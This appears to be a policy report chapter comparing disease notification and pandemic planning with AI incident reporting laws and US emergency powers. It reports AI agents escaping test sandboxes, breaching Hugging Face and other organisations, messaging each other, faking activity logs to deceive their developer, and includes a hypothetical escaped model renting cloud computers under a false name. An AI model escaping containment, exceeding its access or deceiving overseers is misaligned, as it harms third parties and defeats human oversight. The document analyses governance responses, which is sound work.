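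Choosing the phase also took judgement. Under the six-phase rules, the 43 months counted as endemic and mitigated. The researchers labelled them unmitigated instead, because nobody had shown that any measure had lastingly reduced the risk. A minister who read the label "mitigated" might reasonably conclude that the problem was under control.

A correct label helps little if nobody can act on it. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber stopped its tests within days, and regulators knew which companies to call. Deepfake tools, however, had already spread to anonymous users around the world, and no authority could recall them. The signal fell clearly after a TikTok policy in August 2020, while the EU's AI Act had no detectable effect. Comparing a few months before and after an event can't establish the cause, though.

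The researchers conclude that incident database statistics are not enough, and that expert panels should declare the phases, as health authorities do. In the conference abstract, Abraham and colleagues describe the method as a way to structure expert judgement rather than replace it. That seems right, although GPHIN had both experts and written criteria in December 2019 and still sent no alert.

There is demand for declarations about trends in AI incidents. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database announced on its blog that deepfake fraud had become a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian reported this as the finding of a study.

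### Disasters that have not happened yet

The worst AI catastrophes, such as a lasting loss of control, are all in the first phase because nobody has recorded one. Abraham and colleagues stress that the absence of evidence in this phase is not evidence of safety. But they suggest passive monitoring, which suits only harms that start small.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. AI chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 50 per cent every year, the probability of getting through all four would still have been one in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Few people believe the danger was that high, but four years without a catastrophe can't rule it out. We can also infer little from those years about next year's systems, which will be more capable than those used so far.

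Small numbers can mislead even after a disaster has begun. Lipsitch recalls a January 2020 news report that said, correctly at the time, that influenza was a bigger problem than the new coronavirus.

Epidemiologists also lack past data on diseases that have never infected people. Barbara Han, a disease ecologist quoted by the National Academies, distinguishes forecasting, which needs plenty of past data, from predicting the unknown, which requires reasoning from biology. Her team used the traits of bat species to predict which were most likely to carry relatives of Ebola virus, and field researchers later found new Ebola viruses in some of those species. The AI equivalent is testing models for the abilities that a catastrophe would require. These tests narrow down which models could cause a catastrophe, but they don't give the probability that one will happen.

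Near misses are the other possible source of evidence. Abraham and colleagues write that every serious incident may have antecedents in less severe ones, and that responding to fast-growing types of incident may greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. They are right to hedge both claims, because their two case studies didn't test them. They also want legal protection for companies that disclose near misses.

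Safety engineers have argued about precursors since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, estimated that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 harmless accidents for every major injury. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. BP's managers took falling injury rates at their American refineries as a sign of safety before the 2005 Texas City explosion, which killed 15 workers. Reducing slips and falls had done little to prevent an explosion, because they have different causes.

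A near miss is therefore a useful precursor only if the disaster could happen by the same route. Thousands of deepfake frauds provide almost no evidence about loss of control. The Hugging Face attack is much more relevant, because the OpenAI model behind it got past limits people had set for it. But the existing databases aren't designed to pick out such cases. The statistical method used for deepfakes gives an academic demonstration the same weight as a multimillion-dollar fraud. The database's severity ratings seem to measure wider social impact, and even the fatal self-driving crashes were not rated severe.

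Even a relevant precursor doesn't show whether or when a disaster will happen. Bird flu has occasionally infected people since 1997 and has recently spread to American dairy cattle, but it hasn't caused a human pandemic. Health agencies use such infections to decide which vaccines to develop and which farms to monitor. AI regulators could similarly use near misses to decide which safeguards to fix first.

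Unlike a virus, an AI system may be able to deceive the people testing it. A fall in recorded near misses could therefore mean either that the safeguards had improved or that the system had become better at avoiding detection.

Interpreting near misses also requires knowing how many test runs there were. One escape in a hundred runs would be alarming, while one in ten million might reflect a rare mistake in setting up the test. AI companies know roughly how many runs they do but don't usually publish the number, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from the escapes they hear about.

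## Duties to report AI incidents and how they fared in 2026

The law requires doctors to report measles cases to the authorities. AI companies have had far more choice about what to disclose, including how often their systems escape from tests. California, the European Union and New York have passed laws to reduce that choice. The agent incidents of 2026 were an early test of such laws, and California's law didn't require a report of the most serious one.

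### What makes a disease notifiable

A law on notifiable diseases has to specify what counts as a case, who must report it, how soon and to whom, and what protection the reporter gets. In the United States, the standard case definition of measles is a rash lasting at least three days, a fever of at least 101°F (38.3°C), and a cough, runny nose or red eyes, so a doctor who has never seen measles can recognise a probable case. The duty to report generally falls on both the doctor and the laboratory, so one may report a case that the other forgets.

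Most states require doctors to report measles immediately or within a day, often before a laboratory has confirmed it. Federal privacy rules let the doctor give the health department the patient's details without the patient's consent, and the department keeps the name confidential.

Unlike a doctor reporting a disease, an AI company reporting an incident is usually reporting on its own product. The company therefore needs more protection, and the public has more reason to object to that protection.

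### The three laws

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. In Europe, the AI Act contains a general duty to report, and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by other means. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it covered no incidents in 2026.

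| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Injury or death from tampering with a model, theft of its weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | Safety incidents involving frontier models |
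| Who reports | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Act: without undue delay. Code: two days for critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms | 72 hours |
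| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A state oversight office |
| Protection | Exemption from public records law; whistleblower protection for some employees | Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing | No whistleblower clause of its own |

Of the three laws, SB 53 has the clearest definition, but it is narrow. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Apart from the clause on deception, the developer doesn't have to report anything until harm has occurred. If a foreign state copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to tell anyone. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), by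 contrast, an event can count as serious before anyone falls ill.

The original bill was broader. Late amendments limited some categories of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. That is a large omission because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

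SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This reporting is closer to routine surveillance than to an emergency alarm. It could alert officials to a danger before any product reaches the public, although the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

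### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for material that would help them with the test.

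Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and published a statement the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

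Counting from 11 July, Hugging Face informed the public after five days. OpenAI detected the incident after eight days, contacted its victim after nine and published after ten. The International Health Regulations allow a total of three days to assess and report an event. OpenAI contacted its victim one day after detecting the incident, so it was quick by that standard.

It looks much slower when measured from the earlier warnings. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and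 resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The table applies three reporting limits to each possible starting date, assuming that a law had made the event reportable.

| Start of the clock | Three days (IHR, RAISE) | Five days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 15 days (SB 53) | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
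|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: first alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July | 23 |
| 5 July: second alert | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July | 15 |
| 19 July: detection after the attack | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August | 1 |

Under a three-day or five-day limit, a report on either alert would have been due before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day limit, a report on the June alert would have been due on the second day of the attack, and a report on the July alert a week after the attack ended. Fifteen days is too long when the same agents are still running, though it may be reasonable for investigating an accident that is over.

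OpenAI also writes that its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. In public health, the doctor who sees the patient has a personal duty to report, even if the hospital's director doesn't understand the problem. The AI laws put the duty on the company, so a report depends on the news reaching someone senior enough to send one. A better law might assign the duty to a specific role, such as the head of incident response, and protect whoever holds it from retaliation.

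### The Annex 2 questions applied to the attack

Suppose an AI agreement had copied the four questions in Annex 2 of the IHR, with its rule that two yes answers require notification, and an American official had applied them to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July.

*Was the effect serious?* It probably was, though an official could reasonably disagree. The actual damage was modest. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content and that its other public models and datasets were unaffected, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of a platform that many developers rely on, and potential harm counts under the IHR.

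*Was it unusual or unexpected?* Yes, OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

*Was there a significant risk of international spread?* Yes, since agents with open access to the internet can reach computers in any country.

*Was there a significant risk that other countries would restrict trade?* There probably wasn't in July. A government might have blocked a commercial product after such an attack, but the model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

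Three of the answers are yes, and the rule requires only two. The same test would probably have created a duty to notify on 5 July too, because agents that seize control of their developer's own software are unusual and the potential harm was serious. The report would have been due by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet.

It's much less certain that a report would have stopped the attack. An official with good technical advice might have asked OpenAI to keep the tests suspended or to warn the sites its agents were likely to visit, but one without it might have filed the report and waited. Handling one serious case well also wouldn't solve the problem of trivial reports.

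### Whether anyone filed a legal report

California didn't require a report. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that legislators hadn't intended the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

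Most of SB 53's definition plainly didn't fit, since nobody died or was injured. The clause on deception is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The non-profit METR investigated the agents' behaviour and found that they had faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but the test's designers wanted to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could argue that the faked logs didn't increase the risk of a catastrophe enough to count, but the case for a report was still stronger than Snow's short answer suggests.

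OpenAI could have filed a report anyway, and outsiders might not know. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and members of the public to submit confidential reports through a state portal. Hugging Face could also have used the portal. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Its annual summaries begin in 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

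Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report in Europe either. The company might not have had to, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved in the attack, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is not neutral, but SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and auditors might have asked about the June alert. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

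Because no reporting duty applied, officials had to ask for information after the fact. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* incorrectly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. A required report would at least have given every state the same basic facts.

### Slower disclosures

The other incidents took longer to become public, and their timelines are harder to reconstruct. OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to VOA, Australia reported the breach. Neither account says when the breach was discovered or gives the date of any warning to Australian officials, so readers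 can't tell from them whether OpenAI would have met the IHR limits.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these tests therefore took place 91 to 120 days before the disclosure. This delay isn't directly comparable with the IHR's three days, which start when officials learn of an event. Anthropic might have found the breaches only in July, perhaps because OpenAI's announcement nine days before its own had prompted it to search its records. If so, it had been unaware of the earliest breach for about three months.

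Outsiders uncovered some of the other cases. Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company hadn't disclosed. Mission Local notes that SB 53 didn't cover that either. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

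OpenAI published a new disclosure policy on 16 September, promising to lean towards openness even when it wasn't sure that an incident was significant. Four days later, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected it within minutes, though California alleges that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI had published its account by 25 September, five days after the incident. That was much faster than in the spring, but the company could reverse the policy at any time.

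The clearest evidence of under-reporting comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Many of the unreported cases may have been minor, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. Outsiders can't judge how serious they were without descriptions, and California says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all of them.

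### Blame-free reporting or liability

The best argument for blame-free reporting comes from aviation. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

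The American aviation regulator then set up a national system for reporting near misses, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the system in 1976. It removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

OpenAI's June alert is much like United's near miss, because other companies also run hacking tests and a prompt warning could have led them to check whether their own agents were getting out. The EU Code moves slightly toward aviation's approach by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records but doesn't bar the attorney general from using them against the company.

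The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues for liability on the grounds that people who use computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments". It calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. A company that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to build a better environment before anything goes wrong, whereas a reporting rule mostly helps afterward.

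Legal pressure also revealed information that voluntary disclosure hadn't, including the full number of incidents. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the attack with OpenAI's permission, but the terms covered only 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident, both of which a court would ask about.

But the lawsuit shows that disclosing incidents carries legal risk. The complaint uses the September escape, which OpenAI had disclosed within days, as evidence against the company. California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with published material and redacted messages, which is how companies usually behave when they expect every document to turn up in court. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem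 that every major AI laboratory has identified. Rivals may disclose fewer incidents if a company that has disclosed 27 is sued first.

It is also uncertain how much the lawsuit could cost OpenAI. California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and reach a far larger total. California also wants an order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, which could cost the company much more than the fines.

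NASA's aviation reporting system protects pilots who report honest mistakes, but it doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't protect an airline from lawsuits by the families of dead passengers. An AI law could sensibly follow this model by protecting companies and their staff when they promptly report a near miss, while leaving them liable for harm to outsiders. OpenAI could then have reported the June alert without fear of a fine. If it had stayed silent, a court could have held that silence against it after the July attack.

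Deciding what counts as an honest mistake would be difficult. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended, while California says the company knowingly ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards. Both could be true. Unlike a pilot who misreads an instruction, an AI company chooses to take risks when it decides which models to test and which safeguards to switch off. Protection for reports should therefore probably end if a company keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it.

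The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to report serious safety incidents promptly, according to Common Dreams. Another bill would impose a duty of care on them and make them liable if they failed to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Common Dreams expected neither bill to advance before a new Congress sat in January 2027. If both became law without a clause keeping incident reports out of lawsuits, a company's report under the Frontier Act could become the main evidence in a lawsuit under the second bill.

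## American plans for an AI emergency

A report about a runaway AI agent is useful only if the official who receives it knows what to do and has the legal power to do it. American officials have had detailed advice on both since 2024 but have acted on little of it.

### The 2024 assessment of federal readiness

Wasil and colleagues examined whether the federal government could handle an AI emergency. They considered three scenarios: loss of control, theft of a model's weights, and a published model that helps people make biological weapons. For each, they asked how officials would find out and how those officials could respond.

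In the loss-of-control scenario, officials might hear from company researchers, government evaluators, whistleblowers or people discussing AI online, or learn something from the reports required by President Biden's 2023 executive order. Most of these sources depended on people or companies volunteering information. Companies chose whether to let evaluators test their models, and the order required them to share the results of safety tests but not to run any. A researcher who noticed an alarming ability during ordinary work had no duty to report it. Warning in the biological scenario also depended on employees speaking up. In the theft scenario, the best chance of warning was that intelligence agencies would overhear the thieves' plans.

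A warning would then have to reach someone senior. Wasil and colleagues imagine a junior official who takes the call and doesn't know whom to tell, and a senior one who doesn't see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. A health official warned about smallpox would already understand the danger.

Wasil and colleagues say that once the government is convinced that an AI system is dangerous, it should stop work on the system within 48 hours, secure its weights and bring AI and security experts together in that time. They expect the government would later nationalise the most advanced AI development and seek a deal with China. They don't say which law would let officials stop a private company's project. This omission is the weakest part of the paper, because the later steps depend on that legal power.

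Some of the ten recommendations are cheap. The government could train hotline staff to recognise an AI emergency, interview researchers at the leading companies every month, and write and rehearse response plans that include the phone numbers of people at AI and cloud companies. Other recommendations would need new laws or the companies' consent. For example, the government could place permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as it does at nuclear power stations. A new White House office would prepare the plans and alert the president.

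The government lost one of its few sources of information in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and ended companies' duty to share test results. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked agencies to include AI in their plans for cyber incidents. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called the action plan a "high-level blueprint" with open questions about who had the authority to carry it out. In June 2026 Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

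### The pandemic office and the 2016 playbook

Wasil wanted to copy the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created through the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Biden signed the act on 29 December 2022 as part of the spending law for 2023, though Wasil's essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review dates it to 2023. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general.

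The act made the office's director the president's principal adviser on pandemics. An adviser can't order the health department to buy masks, so the office's influence depended on whether the president wanted its advice. The Trump administration left the office largely unstaffed in 2025, although the law that created it was still in force. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity on the National Security Council staff, resigned that July.

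An AI office built the same way could be just as empty after one election. A regulator with its own powers would be harder to sideline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, can order a reactor to shut down without waiting for the White House to act. But a regulator is less closely tied to the president, which would be a drawback in a crisis that involved the armed forces or China.

In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Obama's National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook for dangerous outbreaks. It set out the questions officials should ask at each stage, the decisions they would face and the agencies responsible. Its list of threats included new coronaviruses. Officials using it were supposed to check early whether health workers had enough protective equipment.

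In January 2017 Obama's team took incoming Trump officials through a pandemic exercise, but many of those officials had left by 2020. In May 2018 the council dissolved its global health security directorate, the obvious team to maintain the playbook, and moved the staff to other teams. When the playbook became public in March 2020, the administration said it was out of date and that newer plans had replaced it.

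Between January and August 2019, the health department led a more recent exercise, Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October described a shortage of supplies and confusion over who was in charge. The government had fixed neither problem when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

The United States therefore had a written plan and a recent list of its own weaknesses, but nobody with the money and authority to correct them. It's hard to say how much such a person would have achieved, since countries with active pandemic teams also had terrible outbreaks, and a plan doesn't increase the supply of masks. But the case suggests that plans and exercises help little unless someone is responsible for carrying out the plans and acting on the results of the exercises.

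An AI plan would need an owner even more because it would go out of date faster. A playbook written in 2024, for example, would probably have told officials to start with the reports companies had to submit under Biden's order, and that instruction would have been useless by the middle of 2025.

### Who detects, who declares and who gives the order

In July 2025, the American research institute RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The study found that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with few independent checks. Governments and companies don't share a definition of loss of control, and there is no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency, so in practice nobody in particular is responsible for declaring one.

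Somani and colleagues want governments to agree with AI developers on a definition, track large computing resources and consider requiring incident reports. Developers would write procedures for passing warnings upwards and rehearse them regularly.

A set of RAND exercises shows what can happen without a threshold. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots and other machines had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected, and the responses were hardly compatible. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it was responsible, but wanted its help at once to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI agent.

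In the second half of the game, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world. They concluded that the United States had no plan for this, that the government was poorly placed to shut down the affected machines, and that it would depend on the owners of private networks for information. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance.

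The players included current and former officials, which gives their complaints some weight. But by the report's count, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and RAND wrote the scenario. The same difficulty did appear in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, where players without agreed triggers spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it.

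In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses who should give the orders in an AI emergency. He separates accidents, such as AI systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to follow, from cases in which a system deliberately resists control. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit-breakers like those on American stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. Regulators approved those trading halts in advance, so nobody has to find the right official when prices fall.

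Gruetzemacher wants people to decide how to respond when an AI system resists control, with more drastic steps requiring more senior approval. A developer could handle a problem in a single data centre. Closing many data centres or parts of the internet would be a national decision. Cutting electricity would require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political authority, because it could deprive huge numbers of people of food, water and medical care.

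He suggests that the threshold for each step should roughly match the damage the step would do. Taken literally, this means officials would not order a blackout until an AI system had caused a disaster as bad as a blackout. Elsewhere he compares the damage from a shutdown with the threat from the system, which makes more sense for something that is still spreading.

The larger problem is that officials wouldn't know whose permission they needed until they knew whether they faced an accident or an adversary. The players in the RAND exercises found out who had attacked them only because the organisers told them, after a week of game time. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he leaves out detection and verification, and he doesn't assign any of these decisions to a particular American office.

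He gives recovery more attention than most writers do. Before lifting restrictions, he says, officials should try to make sure the system can't return. They should then concentrate on restoring government, digital infrastructure, banks and supply chains. He also considers a recovery inadequate if it concentrates power or leaves people unable to change course later. That worry is sensible, because whoever took control of the country's computers in an emergency might be slow to give it back.

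Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that food and medicine will still reach people. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of resilience, but he notes that the public can't tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure were lost nationwide.

### The first 48 hours under present law

Suppose an American developer discovers that a copy of its unreleased model is running on computers rented from two cloud companies, one abroad. The model opened the accounts under an invented name and pays the bills with money it earned online. Nobody has been hurt. No court has dealt with a case like this, so what follows is a reading of existing statutes and not settled law.

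On Friday night, no general federal law requires the developer to tell anyone. California's reporting law would at most require a report within 15 days. The American cloud company has probably noticed nothing, because the customer pays on time. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies check the identities of foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. The government therefore lacks the power to require immediate notice from developers and the power to make cloud companies find out who is renting large amounts of computing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would fill the first gap by giving developers at most 24 hours to notify a government agency.

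Suppose the developer calls the FBI anyway. Under a 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents, the FBI leads the investigation, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence provides intelligence. That division of labour is reasonable for a hack, but by Saturday morning the main question is how dangerous the model is, and none of the three is responsible for answering it. The Commerce Department has a centre that tests AI models, but it relies on agreements with companies. The government lacks the right to demand the model, its logs and the help of the engineers who know it. The 2025 proposal calls this right an "intelligence-gathering authority".

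By Saturday afternoon someone may want to declare an emergency. The president can declare a national emergency about almost anything, but the declaration only unlocks powers that other laws contain, and those laws fit badly:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block many transactions, but only against a threat that comes largely from abroad. This model is American.
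- The Stafford Act, the main disaster law, provides money and federal help. It doesn't let officials give orders to a cloud company.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant cyber incident, which releases funds and lets CISA coordinate the response. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect their machines, but it has no such power over private firms.

No federal official can declare an AI emergency that brings its own powers, the way the health secretary can declare a public health emergency.

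On Sunday morning the government wants the computers switched off. The easiest way is to ask the cloud providers. Their contracts generally let them suspend an account opened under a false name, and most would do so within minutes if the FBI explained why. This would probably solve much of the problem, so a fair assessment of American readiness should count it.

Relying on the company to shut down the model might not work if the company couldn't tell which of its thousands of accounts held the model, and closing all of them would cut off a hospital. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant, as it has done before to remove malicious software from privately owned computers without the owners' prior consent. But it would need evidence of a crime, and computer crime laws were written with human culprits in mind. The model's use of an invented name to rent computers might be enough evidence, but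 the case would be harder if the model had rented them honestly.

The president's own powers are no better. The Communications Act of 1934 lets him close facilities for wire communication, but only after he proclaims a state or threat of war, and it's doubtful whether a data centre counts as such a facility. He also can't safely rely on the seriousness of an emergency to justify acting without a law. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. A cloud company might still obey a White House order and leave the question of its legality for later, but its lawyers would spend some of the remaining hours reviewing it first. The government lacks a power to order the temporary suspension of specific computers or accounts, with a judge reviewing the order soon afterwards.

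By Sunday evening the American copy may be off. The developer still has the original and may want to start using it again on Monday, much as OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after an alert in July 2026. No federal official could clearly forbid this, so the government also lacks a power to keep a model switched off until inspectors have examined it. The 2025 proposal would come close, since its "security-strengthening authority" would let an agency demand better security from AI providers after an incident. For the copy abroad, the FBI can quickly ask many foreign police forces to preserve data, but the other country would decide whether to switch off the computers.

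Officials could misuse these powers to switch off a newspaper's website or a political opponent's company. In 2010 three senators proposed a bill to give the federal government emergency powers over private networks. Critics called it an internet kill switch, and it never passed. Players in two of the RAND exercises also raised civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into machines. An order limited to named accounts, which expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it, would avoid some of this danger but would be less useful against a system that had already spread widely.

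New laws might also achieve less than this list of gaps suggests. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 American experts rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures and were not very optimistic about them overall. They answered in early 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and might answer differently now.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

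On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, each company promises controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

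In this report's terms, the accord is closer to prevention than to preparedness. The companies promise to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, which might have kept the model in the scenario from getting out. The accord would add almost nothing once the model was out, because the auditors report to the company's own directors and none of the four layers requires anyone to call the government. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

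Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is the closest thing so far to the office that Wasil proposed. Clayton reports to the president and his chief of staff, and his task includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the leaders is from the Department of Homeland Security, which would handle much of the cyber response and the recovery.

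*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force began work in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It's unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the instruction. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement gave the force no stated authority and no role in enforcing the accord, and that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Companies still have reason to cooperate, since one of the force's leaders runs an agency that can investigate them.

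The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate investigations and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Its founding memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies that break the law, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. None of these categories fits a model acting without anyone's instructions very well.

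Congress could supply the missing powers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, already includes loss of control. The Frontier Act would require incident reports, risk management and outside evaluation. Neither bill has become law.

Clayton's force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by February 2027. He has said it will review existing law and consider what Congress could do. He has pointed to the model of finance, where regulators and banks worked out together how to measure risk. American regulators can also close a failing bank on a Friday and often reopen it under a new owner by Monday, because Congress gave them that power long before the bank got into trouble.

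## China's emergency response system and AI

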